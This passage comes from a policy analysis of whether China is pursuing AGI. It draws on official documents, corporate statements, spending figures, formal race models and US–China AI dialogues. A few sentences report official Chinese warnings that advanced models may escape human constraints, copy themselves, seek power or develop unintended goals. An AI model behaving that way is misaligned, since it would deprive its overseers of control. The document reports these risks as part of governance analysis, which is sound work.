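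The modest reading fits the 15th Five-Year Plan of 2026 less well. The plan calls on China to "explore" ways of developing 通用人工智能, and its next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models (通用大模型). Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the planners were distinguishing AGI from the models that companies already had. She is probably right, since China would not need to explore ways of developing a technology that its companies already sell. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan used the same Chinese term, so Trivium's claim holds only if the term meant something more modest then.

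### What the leaders have said

Xi has talked much more about leading in AI than about AGI. At a Politburo session in 2018 he urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI research and called the technology a way to win the initiative in global competition. At another session in April 2025, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He asked for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software under China's own control, but did not mention AGI, as the analyst Kyle Chan notes in his newsletter, High Capacity.

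The leaders have at least heard from people who take general AI seriously. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed them at the April 2025 session. According to Qian, Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it.

The Five-Year Plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, as a commenter noted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators is specifically about AI, though they include nursing-home beds and forest cover. The closest is a target to raise the core digital industries' share of the economy from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent, according to EUCLERA. If the government thought AGI would decide the balance of world power, the plan would presumably do more than call for exploring it. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled",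 meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close and will change everything.

Official denials of a race deserve little weight. In early 2025 Ding Xuexiang, who directs the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". In ChinaTalk's debate, the believer in a race dismisses this as diplomatic talk meant to calm American policymakers, and it may well have been.

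### Ministries and cities

After the 2023 Politburo meeting, MIIT made 通用人工智能 a priority in a new funding round, along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. MIIT had evidently adopted the leaders' new phrase, but a project of that size could not have competed with the leading American laboratories.

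City governments have used the term more ambitiously. In 2020 the city of Beijing helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with support from MOST and the education ministry. The institute's task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI in the strong sense. In 2023 the city announced measures to share compute, publish training data and explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through robots and brain-inspired systems. The measures also promoted uses in medicine, finance and city administration.

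In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided the field into scientific, spatial, group, brain-inspired and embodied intelligence, the last being AI that learns and acts through a body, such as a robot. By backing all five approaches, Shanghai avoided guessing which would work, but it had to divide its support among them. A city racing to reach AGI first would be more likely to concentrate its money.

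Some other local programmes look more like investment promotion. Anhui adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped to host a national competition in December 2023 that drew more than 300 teams. Winners who brought their projects to Anhui could receive provincial subsidies, some worth millions of dollars. Ulanqab, the data-centre city in Inner Mongolia, held its own contest the same month. An official can use the AGI label to attract companies without expecting any of them to build AGI, much as Guangxi used the 2017 plan to pursue trade with South-East Asia.

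Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, sees these programmes as local trials of a goal the central leadership had set. But the Beijing institute opened three years before the Politburo first used the term AGI. The idea seems to have moved up to the leadership at least as much as down from it. Qian found that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research by presenting it as part of AI+, the national plan for AI diffusion. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising technologies also closely matches what leading Chinese scientists had already said about the path to AGI.

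### What the companies want

The clearest statements of intent to build general AI come from company founders and executives. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has spoken of research on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and on how to keep it aligned with human aims.

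In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He said that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so an AI that could do more than 80 per cent of what people can do would create the world's largest industry. In September he called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Others disagree. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to build it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argues that China is focused on using AI to solve practical problems. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions among Chinese executives, but the heads of Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have also described AGI as a goal.

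Executives' statements are an unreliable guide to what their companies do. Z.ai's chief executive described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public, when he had good reason to sound ambitious. Many of MiniMax's Chinese peers see it as purely commercial, yet in February 2026 it said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Such work is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human help, though according to Qian neither MiniMax nor the institute used the term. Many American researchers expect recursive self-improvement to lead to AGI.

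Many Chinese scientists also imagine a different route to AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects three stages, in which AI learns first from people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally through robots in the physical world. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* reports national and local support for this approach. This route is slower than having AI write better AI, but it suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian suspects that both the chip shortage and sincere belief have shaped this view.

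CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that DeepSeek's rise confirmed a race to AGI between China and the United States, and that the Chinese government shares DeepSeek's goal. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, chose that goal and funded the work himself, so the company's goal is poor evidence of what the government wants.

### How much money, and what for

A concentrated effort to build general AI would need a great deal of compute in a few places. The largest known Chinese investments are smaller than American ones, and most have several purposes. The figures in the table come from ChinaTalk, Brookings and reports on the NDRC's plan for a national data-centre network.

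| Investor | Amount | Average per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (announced 2025) | 380 billion yuan over three years | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
| Bank of China (announced 2025) | 1 trillion yuan over five years | $28 billion | The whole AI industry, including chips, robots, drones and new materials |
| NDRC's draft network (2026) | About 2 trillion yuan over five years | About $60 billion | Data centres with mostly domestic technology |
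| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (2026) | $650 billion in one year | $650 billion | AI |

The gap alone does not show that China is uninterested in AGI. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if American export controls let them buy the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among many small data centres.

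How China used those chips is better evidence of its priorities than how many it had. If AGI had been their main goal, China's leaders could have pooled the chips for a few laboratories, as China once concentrated resources on nuclear weapons. Instead, they let provinces and companies spread the chips out, and they restricted imports of Nvidia chips that the best laboratories wanted.

In the United States, too, the money comes mainly from companies. If a country must have a government project to be in a race for AGI, the United States is hardly in one either, although its companies are spending far more than Chinese companies to build AGI.

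### One state strategy or an American story

Johnson argues that diffusion and AGI are two parts of one state strategy. Diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy, while advanced research gives China control of the technology and a path to AGI. The state builds data centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies turn the results into products. Johnson therefore thinks people who call China's approach practical have misunderstood it, because the practical uses support the pursuit of AGI.

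Johnson is right that a government can promote the diffusion of AI and still want AGI, just as OpenAI sells chatbot subscriptions while trying to build AGI. But he often has to read the goal into documents that do not state it. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech, yet says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". He also argues that AI+ "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark, although High Capacity found no direct reference to AGI in the plan. Counting any support for capable models as pursuit of AGI would include almost every country with an AI policy.

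In September 2025 The Wire China published the opposite case, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership has instead sought growth through the spread of AI. In their view, the companies racing to AGI are American, and they invoke a Chinese rival to argue against regulation and for more energy and data.

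*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a similar view from a Chinese AI expert at a meeting in Tokyo. The expert said there was some Chinese interest in AGI but that it did not drive Party policy or most investment. This is one unnamed person's judgement, given to foreigners at a meeting about cooperation, but it is consistent with the spending.

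Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, uses a problem from game theory called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but someone who hunts the stag alone catches nothing. Graylin sees the United States as chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting good-enough AI to work. The analogy assumes that one country cannot build superintelligence alone, which believers in the race deny. If they are right, China's gains from good-enough AI would do little to make up for missing out on superintelligence.

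Graylin's account of Chinese companies is more persuasive. They compete with one another, and he thinks open-source models became a Chinese strength because individual companies wanted cloud customers, researchers or developers. But he accepts that the state can redirect companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake, so it matters most whether the leadership now sees AGI as one of those interests.

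### Whether the evidence changed in 2026

In 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Chinese officials began to talk much more about the danger of very capable AI. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), he called for stronger AI security. The report does not mention him calling for a Chinese programme to overtake those models.

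Xi made a similar point at the World AI Conference in July, saying that AI should "always remain under human control". Xinhua's commentary on the speech called AI a new engine of economic growth and encouraged its use in every industry, but did not mention AGI.

The most striking statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", so this term also poses a translation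 problem.

The warning suggests that not everyone in the Party thinks of AI as just a tool for factories. CAC's 2024 safety framework had already said that future AI might copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. But believing that very powerful AI is possible does not settle what to do about it. Someone who fears losing control might want to build it first, slow down, or regulate it more closely. The *Qiushi* article called for international governance rather than a race or a pause.

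Chinese companies have changed how they talk about AI more than the government has. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That would matter for the race because the American argument for building AGI first often assumes that AI will keep improving far beyond human ability and give the winner a lasting advantage.

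The NDRC's draft network is the largest change in spending. It would bring more compute under central coordination. A national AGI project would also need this, but the reports do not describe a laboratory with AGI as its goal.

The government has also not taken control of the best models. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 openly in July, apparently without close official scrutiny. The October draft on technology exports would still allow most open releases. When a Chinese model matches Mythos, the state might keep it for itself. Three of ChinaTalk's writers put the odds of this at 10 to 20 per cent, while a fourth, Irene Zhang, put them at 45 per cent.

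Zhang's reasons also apply to a possible AGI project. China kept its nuclear weapons programme secret for years and built whole industrial cities out of foreigners' sight. Outsiders do not know with any confidence how much AI compute China has or who is using it, so a secret project could be hidden among ordinary data centres. The people would be harder to hide, because China has only a small circle of leading AI researchers, many of whom have worked or studied abroad, and their colleagues would probably notice if many of them stopped publishing.

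## What the model of a single racer gets wrong and when it is good enough

Formal models of an AI race usually assume what China wants. They treat each country as a single rational player with one set of payoffs and one choice, then work out what that player would do. Leaving out the ministries keeps the mathematics manageable and doesn't change the forecast for some questions, but it makes the forecast badly wrong for others.

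### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of this work starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The other quantities are:

- **Capability (c).** A team's skill at building AI, which the model draws at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is high, skill largely decides the race. If it is low, recklessness pays.
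- **Safety (s).** The level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity (e).** How much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

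Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1-in-n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The same cut adds ε/n to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the risk, while letting them know their own capabilities raises it to two-thirds. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

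A team in this model can represent a state only if someone chooses one level of safety for all the state's developers and holds one view of how bad a rival's victory would be. The state must also be able to put its whole capability behind one project. A company such as DeepSeek fits these conditions fairly well, because its founder sets its goals and pays for much of its research. China fits them less well. CAC controls which chatbots reach the public but not the models that companies keep to themselves, so it does not set one national level of safety.

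Armstrong and colleagues mostly write about "development teams" and do not claim that each team is a country. Popular arguments about the race are less precise. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases the usual worry as DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China building AGI first. The first three are companies, but China is a country with several competing AI developers.

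The formula above gives a 50 per cent risk if the United States and China count as one team each, and 80 per cent if two American developers and three Chinese ones count separately. The higher figure assumes that Moonshot would mind losing to DeepSeek as much as losing to OpenAI. If average enmity among the five were 0.4, the risk would be 50 per cent again. Treating China as one team can therefore understate the danger, unless its companies mind one another's success much less than they mind an American victory.

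### China as one player in newer models

A more recent model, from the American think tank RAND, is explicitly about countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives up some safety. They assume that governments guide their companies' choices. The first country to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

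The result depends on whether (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. If it is, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is greater, mutual restraint is also stable, and the difficulty is trusting the other side to keep to it.

These invented numbers show both cases. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that the dividing line is a cost of 2. China's expected payoffs are then:

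| | If c is 1 | If c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Only China accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Only the United States accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Now suppose that Chinese officials disagree about the risk, with an industry body putting c at 1 and a security body putting it at 3. If the United States keeps to the baseline, the industry body wants to accelerate (7 against 6) and the security body does not (5 against 6), so no single value of c represents both views. If the United States accelerates, both bodies want China to accelerate too (5 against 3 for the industry body, 3 against 1 for the security body). In this model, disagreement inside China about risk matters only when the United States keeps to the baseline, so a forecaster can treat China as a single player when the United States accelerates.

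Other models make similar assumptions, for different reasons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats states as rational and intent on survival because advocates of racing do so, and argues that a race is dangerous even on those terms. Its argument does not depend on the assumption being true of China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as the "two primary actors" and finds that each would sabotage the other if the game were played only once.

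Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are the most open about what they leave out. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they find that two states can both prefer to pause work on superintelligence if they think losing control of it would do enough harm. But they acknowledge that a nation's policy is made by many people who play "nested games" against one another. Their example is the American electoral cycle. Chinese ministries would be another, which raises the question of whose estimate of the harm counts as China's. The paper's evidence that concern is growing comes mainly from Western experts, American polls and decisions by Western governments, so we can infer little from it about how the NDRC or the Ministry of State Security would judge that harm.

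### An import quota with one decision-maker or two

Divided authority also affects how fast a policy changes. In an example with invented numbers, China imports 100,000 foreign AI chips a year, while a security body wants to import none and an industry body wants 200,000. After a shortage of compute develops over five months, the security body would accept that China needs 50,000 and the industry body wants 400,000.

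If one person sets the quota and wants to disappoint both bodies as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared distances between the quota and what each body wants, the best choice is always the average of the two wishes. Under a different rule, the quota changes only if both bodies agree.

| | Security body wants | Industry body wants | Quota with one decision-maker | Quota if both must agree |
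|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Month 1 | 10,000 | 240,000 | 125,000 | 100,000 |
| Month 3 | 30,000 | 320,000 | 175,000 | 100,000 |
| Month 5 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 225,000 | 100,000 |
| Month 6, when a superior intervenes | 50,000 | 400,000 | 225,000 | 225,000 |

A single decision-maker raises the quota by 25,000 a month, but two bodies leave it unchanged, even though both now want more chips than before. The security body still thinks 100,000 is too many, so it rejects any increase, and the industry body rejects any cut. If a superior then sets the quota halfway between what the two bodies want, it rises by 125,000 in one step.

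The political scientist George Tsebelis calls such bodies veto players, meaning people or groups whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo (*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, 2000). The set of policies that every veto player prefers to the present one is the "winset", and in the example it is empty. Adding veto players cannot enlarge the winset, and it tends to shrink as their views move further apart. In the example, the shortage widened the gap between the two bodies from 200,000 chips to 350,000.

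A deal becomes possible once the security body wants more than 100,000 chips. If it wanted 150,000, it would accept any quota up to 200,000, since that is no further from 150,000 than the existing quota of 100,000 is. The outcome would then depend on which body made the offer. The industry body would propose 200,000 and the security body 150,000, and the other would accept either offer. Tsebelis calls the proposer's advantage agenda control. In Chinese policy, it would belong to whichever ministry wrote the draft.

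The theory needs some adjustment before it fits China. Tsebelis identifies veto players from constitutions and political parties, a method that leaves out Chinese ministries. A ministry's veto also lasts only as long as no superior overrules it. This is why the example ends with a jump, whereas a stalemate between an American president and Congress might continue. Tsebelis also expects bureaucrats to act when a political system cannot produce change, which may help explain why decisions on Nvidia's chips fell to officials who approved purchases case by case and never published the rules.

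The slow progress of the general AI law is ordinary by the standard of other Chinese laws. Rory Truex of Princeton University found that 48 per cent of Chinese laws did not pass within the period the legislature had planned and that about 12 per cent took more than ten years. The abstract of his study is reproduced in NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018). He theorises that the variation comes from divisions within the ruling coalition and sudden bursts of public attention.

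But a delay followed by a jump does not prove that anyone used a veto. A single leader who heard about the shortage only in month 6 would produce the same record. Yipin Wu argues in *The dynamics of policy change in authoritarian countries* that China's leaders have limited channels for getting information, so the government responds too little until a problem becomes severe. According to the study that Wu is summarising, concentrated power also makes change easy once leaders want it, so the change is radical when it comes. To tell a veto from ignorance, an observer has to know what happened during the delay. Evidence that one ministry had approved a purchase while another withheld its consent would point to a veto.

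### Ten small clusters and one large one

Race models also need a figure for each country's capability, which modelers usually estimate by adding up its resources. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, for example, a state's lead combines computing power, research progress and the size of its economy. Adding up chips makes sense when a single owner can use them all for the same job, but it can mislead when many local governments and companies own them.

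In another invented case, ten cities have 10,000 AI chips each. The national total is 100,000, as many as a leading American developer might use in one cluster for a large training run. During such a run, the chips process different batches of text and must regularly combine their results. This is quick over the very fast links inside one data centre, but between cities it can take longer than the calculation itself.

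Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and each parameter's update takes up two bytes. Each exchange then involves 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds over a link between cities that carries 100 billion bits a second. If the chips calculate for 20 seconds between exchanges, they work for 20 seconds out of every 180. The 100,000 chips then do as much as about 11,000 running continuously, so nine of the ten cities add almost nothing.

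Engineers can reduce this loss by using faster links or exchanging updates less often. With one exchange for every 100 rounds of calculation, the chips would be busy 93 per cent of the time, though the model might learn less from each round. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres under present methods, but note that this could change if training across several sites becomes practical. The ten cities would also need compatible chips, and someone with the authority to take all those chips away from their other users at once.

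National chip totals measure capacity for inference much better than capacity for training. Data centers in ten cities can each answer their own users' questions without exchanging data, so their capacity can be added together. A large but scattered stock of chips is therefore better evidence of how widely China can use AI than of whether it can train the best model.

An error of this kind can change a race model's conclusion. In one version of the model by Roussel and colleagues, the winner takes the whole prize and there is fairly little uncertainty. If both states pause, the leading state has a 73 per cent chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance with a lead of 0.3. By their formula, the trailing state would keep to the pause only if it thought losing control would be at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win would be good in the first case, or 3.9 times in the second.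 Suppose China is behind and puts the figure at 3.3. An analyst who counted every chip in China and put America's lead at 0.1 would conclude that a pause could hold, but if the true lead were 0.3, China would have reason to break it.

### One actor with several goals

A defender of the unitary model can accept all this and reply that China is still one actor that wants good models, political control and independence from foreign suppliers, and balances these goals as circumstances change. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic study of open-weight releases, similarly describes China as combining diffusion with control at different layers of the technology. On this view, restricting chips while releasing models openly is not contradictory, because a single actor can use different policies to pursue different goals.

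This reply is weak because it can explain almost anything. In the quota example, the single decision-maker gave both bodies' wishes equal weight. Suppose the quota had stayed at 100,000 throughout the shortage. A defender could say that the leader had come to care more about security, since weights of about 86 per cent on the security body's wish of 50,000 and 14 per cent on the industry body's wish of 400,000 give 100,000. When the quota jumped to 225,000, the defender could say that the weights had returned to 50 per cent each. Some weighting can explain any quota between the two wishes, so the reply rules out none of them.

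Fragmented authoritarianism has the same weakness if its supporters can invent a hidden veto to explain every delay and an order from above to explain every sudden change. Both sides should have to make their predictions in advance. Those who see China as a single actor can estimate its priorities from one decision and use them to predict the next, while those who see bargaining can name the bodies that must agree, and what each wants, before the outcome is known.

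Some observations are also more likely under one account than the other. A single decision-maker has little reason to issue contradictory orders, to reverse itself when outside conditions have not changed, or to compensate its own departments for losing an argument. If local officials follow their own interests, results should vary from place to place with those interests. Several bodies acting at the same time and to the same end would be evidence for a single decision-maker. The table applies these tests to the three cases with the fullest record.

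| | Nvidia chips | Manus | Local data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory orders | Customs barred the H200 in January 2026, and within weeks two ministries had reportedly approved purchases | None known | Beijing endorsed building ahead of demand but also called for orderly growth |
| Reversal without an outside cause | None clear, because a compute shortage came before the softer line on the RTX Pro 5500 | None, because Meta's purchase came before the order | None, because Beijing kept calling for orderly growth |
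| Variation with local interests | None visible | None visible | Strong: provincial targets far exceeded the national one, and Guangxi used AI to court South-East Asia |
| Compensation for a loser | Possible: developers could import chips for training while chipmakers kept inference | None known | None known |
| Synchronised action | Three agencies discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025 | Ministries and Chinese investors worked towards the same result | Partial: most new compute went to official hubs, but counties kept building |

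The variation among provinces is the best evidence of division, because it appears across hundreds of documents and a unified government would have had little reason to plan it. The contradictory signals on the H200 are weaker evidence because they come from a few anonymous sources. Synchronised action is strong evidence of central control only when some of the bodies involved had a reason to resist. Three agencies would all have had obvious reasons to favour Chinese chips over the weak H20, so their agreement is little evidence of who was in charge.

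The Manus order is harder for bargaining theory to explain, because it went against official encouragement for companies to expand abroad and no public resistance followed. But ministries rarely resist in public, and one successful order is a small sample. The evidence for the unitary account would be stronger if ministries and provinces all promptly carried out a series of orders that went against their interests.

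### Where the simple model is good enough

The unitary model works best on matters the top leader has already settled. Lower bodies may still disagree, but they cannot hold up the decision. This is like starting the quota example in month 6. China's nuclear weapons programme, which had few targets and almost unlimited resources, was such a case. A decision to stop a prominent company can be another.

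A crisis should have a similar effect, since it brings a dispute to the leader at once instead of leaving it with the ministries for months. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival might attack American data centres before they could produce a superintelligence. In China, that decision would fall to the Party leadership, to which the army answers directly, and a forecaster could reasonably ignore the NDRC. But Allison developed his criticism of the unitary model by studying the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders were paying close attention. The model may predict what a leader will order in a crisis and still fail to predict what a military unit or a company will do with it.

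The single-racer model also works when the bodies concerned want nearly the same thing. Under what Tsebelis calls absorption, veto players whose views lie between the two most distant positions on an issue make no difference to which changes are possible. A forecaster therefore needs to study only the two bodies that are furthest apart among the seven that signed the rules on generative AI. If those two are close, treating all seven as a single decision-maker will give much the same answer as modeling them separately.

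The single-racer model is also good enough for forecasting China's long-run direction. The agencies in the Nvidia dispute all leaned towards domestic chips, so you could predict that China would try to depend less on American suppliers without knowing anything about its ministries. You would have needed that knowledge to predict how many H200s would arrive by October.

### What changes in a forecast

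The clearest difference is in how China responds to American export controls. A pure racer would buy whatever Washington released, but if Chinese officials also set a limit, direct imports depend on the lower of the two limits. In the quota example, if Washington raises the number of chips it will license from 50,000 to a million, imports rise only to 100,000, because the two Chinese bodies cannot agree on a higher quota. Further American concessions would not increase imports unless China raised its quota. The result would be the same if one leader in Beijing had chosen the limit, so the forecast depends on China having more than one goal, whether or not its agencies are divided.

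Divided authority matters more for the timing. A single decision-maker would probably adjust the quota moderately as the shortage grows. With two veto players, the quota will probably stay the same for a while and then change suddenly by a large amount. Suppose the quota is 100,000 chips, and in any three-month period there is a one-in-four chance that a superior will intervene and raise it to 225,000. The average forecast for the end of the first period is about 131,000 chips, but the quota will be either 100,000 or 225,000. There is a 68 per cent chance that the jump will have come within a year. A company planning its purchases would do better to prepare for both outcomes than for the average.

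Export controls also affect groups inside China differently. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a project on automating policy analysis, simulated the response to America's 2022 chip controls with language models playing 13 parties, including China's government, chip factories, AI laboratories and public. The simulated Chinese companies wanted narrower controls, while the simulated government was content for the controls to stay because they gave it a mandate for self-reliance. Yet none of the 77 coalitions that formed included both American and Chinese parties. The simulation reflects how language models interpreted the records they were given, so it is weak evidence about real officials, but it illustrates how a country can be divided over a policy at home and still act as a bloc abroad.

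The unitary model can also mislead about which activities a control will affect. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, restricting chips may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Scarce chips may even encourage open releases, because foreign users run the models on their own chips. A forecaster who took an increase in open releases as a sign that the controls had failed would be confusing a company's commercial strategy with the country's capability.

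A forecast also has to account for how American officials see China. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that they judge a Chinese technology partly by how much control the state seems to have over private companies and how closely civilian and military industry seem to be linked. From the 1990s, the United States tried to approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that would directly strengthen the Chinese military. As Xi's policies drew more of Chinese society into national security work, American officials found civilian and military uses harder to tell apart and moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot warns that the paper is a single case study.

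Treating China as one actor for this reason is a precaution, and it can be sensible even if most Chinese companies have no military customers. But it may also bring those companies closer to the state. A developer that can no longer buy American chips has more reason to want Huawei to succeed, an aim Beijing would otherwise have had to impose on it.

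## What divided authority means for AI talks with China

Washington can restrict chip exports without Beijing's consent, but an agreement on AI safety is useful only if China keeps its side. That requires someone to speak for China, someone to commit its ministries, and bodies to carry out the agreement, and in AI the same people seldom do all three.

### From Geneva to the 2026 dialogue

The US and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sheehan lists the Chinese participants in the order China gave them: the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, MOST, the NDRC, CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Party's foreign policy commission. The foreign ministry led the delegation through its department for North America and Oceania, which handles relations with the United States and does not specialise in AI. Most of the bodies that govern civilian AI therefore took part,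 but the foreign ministry had no authority over the others. The talks produced no agreement, though Biden and Xi said that November that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

China has sent officials from different parts of government to other meetings on AI. Wu Zhaohui, a former AI scientist and a vice-minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology, went to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, went to the Paris summit in 2025. The change was partly due to how the hosts invited China. Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, while France invited them early and at leader level.

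Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026, and Sheehan assessed who might represent China. The table compares the four main candidates, and part of the comparison is inferred from their duties.

| | Practice with American officials | Whom they could commit | What they could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Lifeng, a vice-premier and Politburo member | Long, as the Treasury secretary's counterpart in trade talks | Economic ministries, at least informally | Nothing directly |
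| NDRC | Limited on AI | Itself, and others only by persuasion | Funding, compute and AI+ |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Long | Itself | Diplomatic exchanges |
| CAC | Little | Itself and the bodies under it | Registration and testing of models |

He Lifeng used to run the NDRC, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. But Ding Xuexiang formally oversees the NDRC within the State Council, and CAC works for a commission chaired by Cai Qi. Both Ding and Cai sit on the Politburo Standing Committee and outrank He Lifeng. He Lifeng could therefore negotiate with the Americans about AI, but could not give orders to CAC, the main AI regulator.

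If the foreign ministry led again, Sheehan expected it to use its arms control department, which he thought would be an improvement on 2024. That department now coordinates AI policy across the ministry, and its head has the title "coordinator for AI affairs".

### What the dialogue has produced

The job of discussing AI with the United States went to He Lifeng. On 20 September he met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent had expected to discuss both open- and closed-weight models. MOFCOM then announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations and would follow up through the same consultations, according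 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The foreign ministry, which led the 2024 talks, seems to have had a much smaller part. In early October a reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

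The foreign ministry still speaks publicly about AI, but with a different emphasis from other Chinese voices. In September it rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Two months later the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. These positions are compatible, since someone can fear the technology and also distrust American companies' motives, but a foreign official could have quoted either statement as China's view of the danger.

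Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in late September to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are close, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one keeps "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

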